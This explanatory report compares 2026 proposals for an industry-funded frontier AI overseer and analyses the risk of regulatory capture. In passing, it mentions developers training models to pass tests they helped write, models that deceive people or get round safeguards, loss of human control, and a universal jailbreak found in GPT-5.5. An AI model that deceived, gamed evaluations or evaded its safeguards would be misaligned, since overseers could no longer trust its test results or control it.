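# Industry funding, industry consultation and the risk of capture in frontier AI regulation

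## What industry funding, consultation and regulatory capture mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. In 2026 several leaders of those companies proposed an overseer for frontier AI that the industry would largely pay for. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described one version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a US standards body funded mostly by industry, whose tests would at first be developed in consultation with the companies. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Both plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private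 body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers.

When AI companies fund a regulator and advise it every day, its decisions may lean towards them. People who expect this usually call it regulatory capture, a term that covers anything from bribery to informal social contact. How justified the worry is depends a good deal on how the companies' money reaches the regulator and who else advises it.

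### Ways to pay for a regulator

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency out of general taxation. A user fee is a payment a company makes to its regulator for a review, a licence or continued supervision. Under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), for example, drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the FDA commits to review deadlines. A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry, set by a law or formula and not tied to any one decision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority raises most of its budget in roughly this way, from yearly charges on the firms it oversees.

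Membership dues are the fees a private body's members pay to belong to it. *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (Constellation Research, 2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that is funded by member fees and falls under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US government's markets regulator.

| Funding | Who sets the amount | Who can withhold it | Can a payer leave for another regulator? |
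|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | The legislature, usually every year | The legislature | Companies do not pay, so they have nothing to take away |
| User fee | The legislature, or the regulator within legal limits, often after talks with industry | The legislature, by letting the fee law lapse; a company, by not applying | Only if another body can grant the same permission |
| Levy | The legislature, or the regulator under a formula | No single company can lawfully do so | Only by changing its business or legal form |
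| Membership dues | The body's own board, sometimes subject to a government agency | Any member that is free to resign | Yes, unless the law makes membership compulsory |

A company that pays a large part of a regulator's budget, and can take the money elsewhere, can put pressure on the regulator without ever threatening to leave. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that banks sometimes choose their markets or legal form so as to come under the least rigorous regulator. US brokers have much less freedom, because the law requires most of those who deal with the public to join an association of FINRA's type, and FINRA is the only one. SAFA would have no such law behind it, and its founders had not settled who could or must join, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese news report.

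User fees are an intermediate case. A drug company must pay the fee to have its drug reviewed, and no other agency can approve the drug for the US market. But Congress has to renew the fee law every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the drug industry beforehand. The industry therefore has a regular collective say over the programme, even though no single company can withhold its share.

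A regulator funded with public money does not depend on payments from the companies it oversees, but they can still influence it by lobbying legislators to cut its budget.

### Ways to consult the industry

Regulators consult companies because companies have information that regulators need. Forms of consultation differ mainly in how much outsiders can see and whether people with other views take part.

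Written comments are the most open form of consultation. Under US notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a draft rule, anyone may comment on it, and the agency must answer the significant points when it issues the final rule. The comments are public, so a researcher can later compare what a company requested with what it got. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the 2014 book, count this procedure among the existing defences against capture.

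Private meetings leave much less of a record. They often take place before a draft exists, when the agency is still deciding what the problem is, and only the people in the room hear the argument. Some agencies publish a log of who attended, but it seldom includes the substance of what they said.

An advisory committee is a standing panel of outsiders that gives an agency recommendations. US law requires most federal committees to meet in public and to have a fair balance of viewpoints. The agency still picks the members, and in a young technical field many of the obvious candidates have worked for the companies or received research funding from them.

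Seconded staff are employees whom a company lends to a regulator, usually for some months. They give the regulator current expertise that it could not afford to hire. But their careers are with a company it supervises, and they may write first drafts that no outsider sees.

Negotiated commitments go further than advice because the regulator bargains and both sides make concessions. The review deadlines under PDUFA are an example. Companies outside the negotiations, and the public, see the terms after the main parties have agreed on them.

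Testing AI models adds another difficulty, because a company that helps write a test may also train its model to pass it. To address this, Hassabis proposed that the body update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that companies could not see in advance.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a result or process that consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry ...". It can happen in the text of a law or in the way officials apply it, but a single bad decision does not count as capture.

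A hypothetical example shows what the definition leaves out. A regulator must decide how long to hold a new AI model for testing before release. Its first draft sets 90 days, but the final rule sets 45, which is what the largest developer wanted.

- **Agreement.** The regulator's own engineers timed the tests, found that 45 days was enough, and changed the draft before any company wrote in. The developer is pleased but had no part in the result.
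- **Influence.** The developer sent in timing records. The engineers reran the tests and the records held up. The developer did change the rule, and the public lost nothing by it.
- **Capture.** The developer knew that the tests for help with biological weapons take 80 days, and left them out of its records. It also warned the regulator's board that it would stop paying its dues if the 90 days stayed. The board gave way, and did so again on the next two rules.

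The final rule is the same in each case, so someone who knows only that the rule is 45 days and that the developer likes it cannot tell which history led to it.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for evidence of how a policy came about before anyone calls it capture. A claim of capture should first define the public interest precisely enough that a critic could prove the definition wrong. It should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, it should show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough.

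Several famous examples of regulatory capture are poorly supported by evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss answer that it records one interested man's forecast and does not show what the commission did. The Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting also has a reputation as a favour to existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report that a study of the episode found essentially no evidence of capture, since every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

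Carpenter and Moss think the best American case of regulatory capture is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-abolished agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. Even there, they find proof of the airlines' intent and action elusive.

The required public-interest benchmark is also hard to establish. Engstrom (2013) points out that any claim of capture assumes a difficult counterfactual about what policy would have been without the industry's influence. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests using statutes as the benchmark. Where Congress has passed a law, the president has signed it and the courts have upheld it, an analyst can ask whether the agency has drifted from it towards the industry. This works for the FDA, but a private AI standards body with no statute would lack such a benchmark, and critics would have to build their own account of what it should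 have done.

### Why the definition matters

Other writers use "capture" far more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó under which special interests capture the state whenever they affect its actions, in any form. By that definition, every regulator that has learned something from a company and acted on it is captured, and the invented case above contains two captures instead of one. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives, as a recent example of capture, a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to read the rules for high-risk AI narrowly. The white paper is good evidence that a company tried to influence regulators, but it does not show that any rule changed or that the public was worse off.

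Loose use of the term "capture" also lets groups that lose a regulatory dispute accuse the winners of it. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents and found that groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether it was captured. Yackee argues that groups are more likely to apply the label when they fail to get what they want. Reiss (2012) would stop using the term for close relations between regulator and industry, arguing that it condemns the relationship in advance and hides its benefits.

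Carpenter and Moss expect their strict definition to miss some real cases of capture, because evidence of intent is usually in a company's files. The definition also excludes a kind of bias that matters a great deal for industry funding. If a regulator softens a rule because its managers fear losing a large member's dues, although nobody at the company has asked for anything, the decision favours the company but is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. It is also not capture when officials come to share the industry's outlook, unless companies deliberately worked to produce it. Evidence that a funding system biases decisions is therefore useful even when nobody can prove capture.

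### Strong and weak capture

Capture also varies in degree. It is strong when the industry's influence does so much harm that the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator. It is weak when that influence makes regulation less useful to the public than it could be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation.

Moss and Carpenter express this as a formula. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η (eta) the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having. Without capture, the rule deserves support if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong if B − K − C falls below η, and weak otherwise.

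If η is zero, a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 40 can lose 50 to industry pressure and still be worth keeping, so even extensive capture counts as weak here. A rule with benefits of 50 and costs of 45 does net harm once capture takes more than 5. Whether capture is weak or strong therefore depends on the rule's original net benefit as well as on how much of it industry pressure removed. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer weak capture at most, and they conclude that finding capture is usually a reason to repair a regulator rather than abolish it.

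### Too lenient, or too hard on rivals

An industry can capture regulation by making it either weaker or stricter. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get rules that are weaker than the law intended, or get officials to enforce them weakly. The shorter testing period in the invented case is an example. In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. If the same developer had pressed for a mandatory audit that it could easily afford but a small rival could not, and the audit had not improved safety, the stricter rule would still have harmed the public.

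The scholars who developed capture theory in the mid-twentieth century worried mainly about entry barriers, but Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably more common today. Most of the worry in AI policy is also about corrosive capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who were chiefly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. However, 李 reports that some people in the industry worry that SAFA will shut out competitors, particularly developers of open-source models.

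A single body could regulate its founders too lightly and everyone else too heavily. Counting its rules or judging how strict they look would not reveal this. An analyst would have to ask who bears the cost of each rule and what risk the rule reduces.

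## The proposals for an industry-funded frontier AI overseer

In May 2023 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate committee to create a federal agency that would license AI. According to ControlPlane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going*, he also called for mandatory safety tests and independent audits. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that industry self-regulation was a useful first step but that governments would have to intervene. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and a means of enforcement, possibly licences.

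In 2025 Dean Ball, a US technology policy analyst, proposed a system of competing private overseers certified by the government. A developer that chose to join one would gain protection from some lawsuits. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Mark Thomas explains that in this kind of model, every member would lose its protection if one member's safety lapse led the government to withdraw the body's certification. California legislators have considered a related bill, SB 813, under which a state commission would license private verifiers that could give AI companies similar legal benefits.

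### Thomas's supervised private regulator

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, made a different proposal in the same article, published on 29 April 2026. The proposal would create a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for AI like FINRA, an industry body whose rules a government agency can approve, change or reject. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion.

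In the April version, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join the SRO. The agency would make the Frontier Model Forum, an existing group the leading developers use to coordinate on risk, the SRO. Developers would pay fees to fund it, and each would hold a seat on its board alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Developers could also lend the SRO research and safety staff to help write its audit rules. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members.

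In Thomas's example of how a rule might work, a developer whose new model scores above a set limit on a test of biological risk must run further tests and send the SRO the results. If the results are inadequate, the developer must make the model safer or hold it back. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the SRO can suspend the model and impose a fine. If the SRO did nothing, the supervising agency could sue to suspend the model.

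By late July several companies had published their own plans, and Thomas set out a more detailed design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). The main change was that companies providing computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy as a percentage of spending on computing, and the supervisor would have to approve the SRO's budget.

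If the levy were 0.1% and customers spent $300 billion a year on computing, the SRO would receive $300 million a year. A developer responsible for a tenth of that spending would bear about $30 million, and could avoid the charge only by buying less computing power. Google, which both sells computing power and builds models, would pay part of the levy directly.

Thomas also dropped the idea of giving every company a permanent board seat. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who have no material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors. Thomas wants the independent governors of an AI body to have a similar majority of two or three. The member companies would elect the industry governors, although each founding company might at first need its own seat for political reasons. A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of most industry governors and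 most sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Only the board could remove a governor. Thomas considers this important because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency will be open to political pressure.

The supervisor would develop from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. No SRO rule could take effect without the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could require the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. A company that disputed a penalty could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

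Membership would be compulsory for any organisation with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when Thomas wrote. The supervisor would eventually replace the threshold with a test of what models can do. Members would have to safety-test their models, even those meant only for internal use. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them.

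The full scheme would need an act of Congress. As an interim step, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for organising industry in the interests of national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Once CAISI had approved the group's standards, the government could then make compliance with them a condition of federal contracts.

### The June frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

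OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June 2026. Only Google proposed an industry-funded regulator.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* appeared first, on 2 June 2026. It called for Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it with an appropriation. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safety measures but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

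Under this plan, industry would pay for audits but not for the public evaluator. Large developers would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they were following their safety frameworks and the law. CAISI would also certify outside assessors to examine, for example, model security and how much AI was speeding up its own development.

Anthropic followed on 10 June. According to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), the company asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a rigorous federal one. In its framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that a government agency oversee developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, offensive cyber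 operations, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the full report, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish its own assessment. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might seek out the least demanding evaluator. To guard against this, it suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggested that evaluators could be paid with public money or from a common industry fund, so that none depended on a single developer. Ideally, in Anthropic's view, a government agency would be able to do the evaluations itself.

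Anthropic left open how much power the agency should have to stop a dangerous model. One option would let it impose fines, forbid further releases until a developer corrected its violations and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Another would require it to seek each of these remedies in court. Policymakers could start with a lighter approach and revisit it later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a firmer position and wanted an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with power from the first day to block a release.

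Google's plan is much closer to Thomas's. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, introduced it on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, modeled on industry-funded bodies such as FINRA. Its board would combine independent directors and industry representatives, but Google did not say in what proportion. A federal agency would supervise the FARO and have the final veto, and Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy departments for this role. Developers of frontier models would become members, and the initial threshold could be 10²⁶ operations.

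At first the FARO would mostly check whether companies followed their own procedures. Every frontier developer would publish a safety framework, and professional auditors would assess each year whether the developer had followed it. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finalized their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits against common technical standards would come later.

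It is unclear how much of this would be compulsory from the start. Google says existing bodies of this type write binding rules for their members, but Walker calls the audits voluntary, and the white paper suggests only that developers "could" hire auditors in the early period.

### Hassabis's standards body and the Treasury plan

While the companies were publishing these plans, the US government was restricting individual models without a settled procedure. In June, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted.

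Hassabis published his essay on 14 July, after months of private talks with the administration, other AI companies and European officials. He proposed a federally overseen body, either a public-private partnership or an SRO. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceived people or tried to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

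Once the tests had proved effective, the arrangement could become compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. The body would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, regardless of their country of origin or whether their developers release them openly. Less capable models from start-ups or universities would be exempt. If the danger seemed serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

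Hassabis wrote that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In the interview with Axios he said that independent members should hold a majority of seats, with the others going to industry, government and the open-source community. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. Altman praised the proposal, although he had argued for a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. This forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance.

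Three days after the essay, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar design, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The article, which also appeared in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies would help set its safety standards, as would Wall Street firms, which wanted protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was still unclear who would fund the regulator, which tests it would use and how the SEC would supervise it.

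The legal attraction of choosing the SEC was its explicit statutory power to delegate authority to SROs and oversee them. Fortune (2026) describes it as the only federal agency with such power, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a similar body that writes reliability rules for the power grid. Thomas accepts that the SEC has unmatched experience with SROs, but doubts that it has the technical staff or security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

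### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed new AI regulation, according to 李. Stan reports that it failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government was involved further. Congress was also making little progress ahead of the November midterm elections.

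Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing an AI safety standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. By then the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere had accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

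According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026), the companies hoped to launch SAFA, without government oversight, by the end of the year or in early 2027. In June, OpenAI had written that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules for frontier AI.

信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* (2026) reports that SAFA's standards would be voluntary. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and decide what qualifications auditors need. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that it would also turn companies' existing general safety promises into specific practices. The founders had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members of the working group thought that CAISI lacked the resources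 for the growing amount of testing and wanted to add more evaluations to its work. How the two bodies would divide the testing was also undecided.

SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. The working group did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, although their models could be covered later if they became capable enough.

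Several of the people under discussion for senior posts had worked in government. Those considered for chief executive, chair and other leading roles included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the investor David Friedberg; and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who advised the White House on AI until June 2026. 金融界 reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about the chief executive post. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advised CAISI and sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

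### The terms compared

Of those who want industry to pay for the overseer, only Thomas has set out in detail how to collect the money. Google and Hassabis do not say how they would divide the cost among companies, so it is hard to tell how much financial pressure one large developer could put on the overseer.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who governs | Who can overrule it | What it would test or check | Is taking part compulsory? |
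|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 June | Taxpayers for CAISI; developers for their own audits | Commerce Department | CAISI's findings are advice, and developers decide on release | The most capable models, before public release | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity |
| Anthropic, 10 June | Public money or a common industry fund for evaluators, as options | A government agency | The courts | Four catastrophic risks | Yes, for developers above the thresholds |
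| Google, 25 June | Industry | Independent and industry directors | A federal agency | Company procedures first, models later | Frontier developers become members; audits start as voluntary |
| Hassabis, 14 July | Mostly industry | A mixed board with an independent majority | The federal government, in a way not yet specified | Dangerous abilities and deception, up to 30 days before release | Voluntary at first, compulsory later |
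| Bessent plan, 17 July | Undecided | An independent regulator | The SEC | Undecided | Not reported |
| Thomas, 30 July | Computing providers, through a levy | A board with an independent majority | A federal supervisor, then the courts | Members' models, including those for internal use | Yes |
| SAFA, 24 September | No formula reported | Leaders not yet chosen | No government agency | Standards for outside tests, incident reports and auditors; its own testing undecided | Voluntary standards; membership rules undecided |

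## The case for industry money and close consultation

Supporters of an industry-funded overseer make four main arguments. Testing frontier models takes engineers and computing power that legislatures seldom pay for. The companies know the most about the models. Rules for AI have to change faster than a government agency can write them. And a president has less control over a private board than over a federal agency. These arguments have appealed even to some opponents of regulation. According to Fortune, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed licensing, thought Hassabis's plan had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

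### Money for engineers and computing

Hassabis writes that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" for the body to attract first-rate staff and run large-scale tests. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $195,200 in Washington, according to IFP, a US think tank. Special hiring rules let CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), pay some senior researchers more. But Thomas argues that Congress "does not write statutes allowing civil servants to earn $1 million".

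CAISI had about $15 million to spend in the 2026 financial year, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. At Thomas's price, that would hire 15 engineers and leave nothing for computing. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 per employee, including overheads, it would support about 43 people. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a basic service and $84 million to do everything the administration assigned it in the AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

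Congress and the administration have moved slowly towards these sums. For the 2027 financial year, NIST (2026) requested an increase in CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, but the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved Obernolte's bill in June. The bill would authorise funding, but Congress has to vote the money separately. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

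The best reply is that $84 million is a small sum for the US government, about the price of one F-35A fighter jet. IFP expects computing to cost only 8% as much as staff and overheads, so most of the money would go on salaries. If Congress preferred not to use general taxation, it could fund a public agency through a levy on computing, as Thomas suggests. If customers spent $300 billion a year on computing, for example, a levy of 0.03% would raise $90 million.

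Thomas accepts that, in theory, Congress could give a government regulator industry funding, freedom from the federal pay scale and faster procedures. But Congress has never combined all three in one agency, though it has repeatedly done so in SROs. Some agencies have some of these features. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by charges on those banks and sets its own pay scale, though its salaries are far below $1 million.

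### What the UK has bought with public money

The UK's AI Security Institute offers the best test of whether a government can hire experts without matching what the companies pay. It is a taxpayer-funded part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) set its budget at £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current work. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

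Most of the AI Security Institute's offers for specialist technical posts fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a generous pension. At October 2026 exchange rates the top of that range is about $195,000, which is almost exactly the maximum on the ordinary US federal pay scale and about a fifth of Thomas's benchmark. Yet the institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its senior researchers include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing. CAISI's difficulties therefore cannot be due to the federal pay ceiling alone.

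Some of the institute's success came from changing how it hired. AI companies often take about a week from application to a new employee's first day, far faster than normal civil-service competition allows. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the commission used its power under UK law to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. From 2024 the commission approved whole classes of the institute's appointments in advance, on condition that candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored how the institute used this freedom, then expanded it, and has since offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

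The institute has also published findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, and it published the result (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

However, the institute depends on collaboration with the companies for early access to their models, because no UK law obliges a developer to hand over a model before release. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that companies usually grant such access at their own discretion, for one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could offer less time with the next model. This gives companies leverage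 over the institute, even though they do not pay its running costs.

The UK's October budget included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to twice that amount, £200 million, in resources for the lab, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

It is also unclear how far the UK result would apply to the United States. Some researchers will accept a large pay cut for public service, and 100 of them may be enough for an institute that advises government. An overseer that had to test every frontier model before release and defend its decisions in court might need many more. The institute's leadership is also thin. Its director is an interim appointment, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up that full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the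 Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The European Union has gone further on legal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. When the Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. That figure is not comparable with the UK institute's 100 technical staff, because it includes lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and the office also has to enforce the Act.

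### Knowledge inside the companies

Thomas argues that companies' inside knowledge would let them draft better rules than officials could, and faster. There is good evidence that governments know too little. IFP reports that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about frontier models secret, and that policymakers get infrequent, sanitised briefings. Weeks after Anthropic released its Mythos model, which could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help, the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

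Companies also had safety procedures before governments did. Gadinis points to Microsoft, where an internal panel has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis even argues that the EU's AI Act copied almost intact the system firms had already built.

To draw out this knowledge, Thomas proposes that each developer name safety officers, who would together form a standing committee with a direct line to the SRO's board. Its model is a technical committee at the body that writes reliability rules for the North American power grid. The SRO could also require officers who approve important safety tests to hold a licence. They would risk losing it if they signed off a misleading test, but could take it to another employer if they refused.

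The best reply is that a regulator can obtain information without giving the companies that hold it money or votes. A law can require developers to provide access, as EU law does, and can punish them for leaving things out. A seat on the regulator's board would do little to make a company more candid about a result that might delay its product.

People outside the companies also have relevant knowledge. Outsiders at the UK institute found the jailbreak in a company's model. Tests of whether a model helps with chemical or biological weapons need expertise and classified information that the government holds, and IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests with other federal agencies. Kent Walker of Google similarly says on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026) that Google's proposed body would complement testing by classified agencies and national laboratories rather than replace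 it.

Thomas's own account of the board supports part of this reply. Technical staff would draft the rules, and the governors would approve them and hear disputes. Governors would need to understand AI, but Thomas rates judgement and political skill above academic distinction. The companies' expertise is therefore a stronger reason to borrow their engineers or consult them about a draft than to give their representatives a vote on how much risk the public should bear.

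### Speed

Google writes, "Frontier AI is moving too fast for traditional bureaucracy." Walker adds that a rule written into law may stay in place for years, while models advance every few months. A federal agency that used notice and comment for each change could not meet the quarterly update schedule in Hassabis's plan.

But notice and comment applies to binding rules, and much of the need for quick change is in the tests, which CAISI and the UK institute can already rewrite without rulemaking. Congress could require testing by law, let an agency's scientists choose the tests, and give companies the right to appeal a test they think is unsound.

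There is also disagreement about how often the tests need replacing. IFP expects a set of evaluations to go many years without major updates, so CAISI could hire heavily at first and later move engineers to other work. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are closer to Hassabis. They point out that models soon score near the maximum on a benchmark, and that a certificate from one date means little for a system that keeps changing. Recent experience favours their view, since developers now release new frontier models every few months, and each tends to make some existing tests too easy. If so, the overseer would need a permanent team of test-writers, and its speed would depend partly on its funding. The FDA reviewed drugs faster after user fees paid for more reviewers, and it remained a government agency.

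A private self-regulatory organization (SRO) would not automatically be fast either. Thomas warns that an SRO left to itself would write one set of rules that satisfied its statute "and then stop". Thomas's remedy is for the supervisor to threaten to write the rules itself. Under the private nondelegation doctrine in US constitutional law, a private group's rules also cannot bind anyone until a government agency has approved them, so even an SRO that drafts quickly must wait for its supervisor.

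Kevin Frazier, the law school programme director who interviewed Walker, also worried that an AI body might end up as slow as the agencies it was meant to improve on. He pointed to the SEC, which has gradually tightened its control over FINRA. Walker agreed that the design should learn from earlier bodies, but did not explain how it would avoid that outcome.

The government can also act quickly when it wants to. In June it restricted Anthropic's models overnight, but it lacked a known procedure for doing so. Hassabis told Axios that the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Either a public agency or a private body could provide a procedure, as long as it was written before the next emergency.

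### Control by the president

The fourth argument became much stronger in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. A 1935 ruling had let Congress protect the heads of certain agencies from dismissal. The president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of these. The court sided with him, and Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House.

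Thomas concludes that Congress can no longer make an AI regulator independent by giving its leaders fixed terms. An SRO would be a private non-profit, so its board would be "beyond presidential removal power". Thomas proposes that board members serve staggered terms of more than four years, so that they outlast a presidential term.

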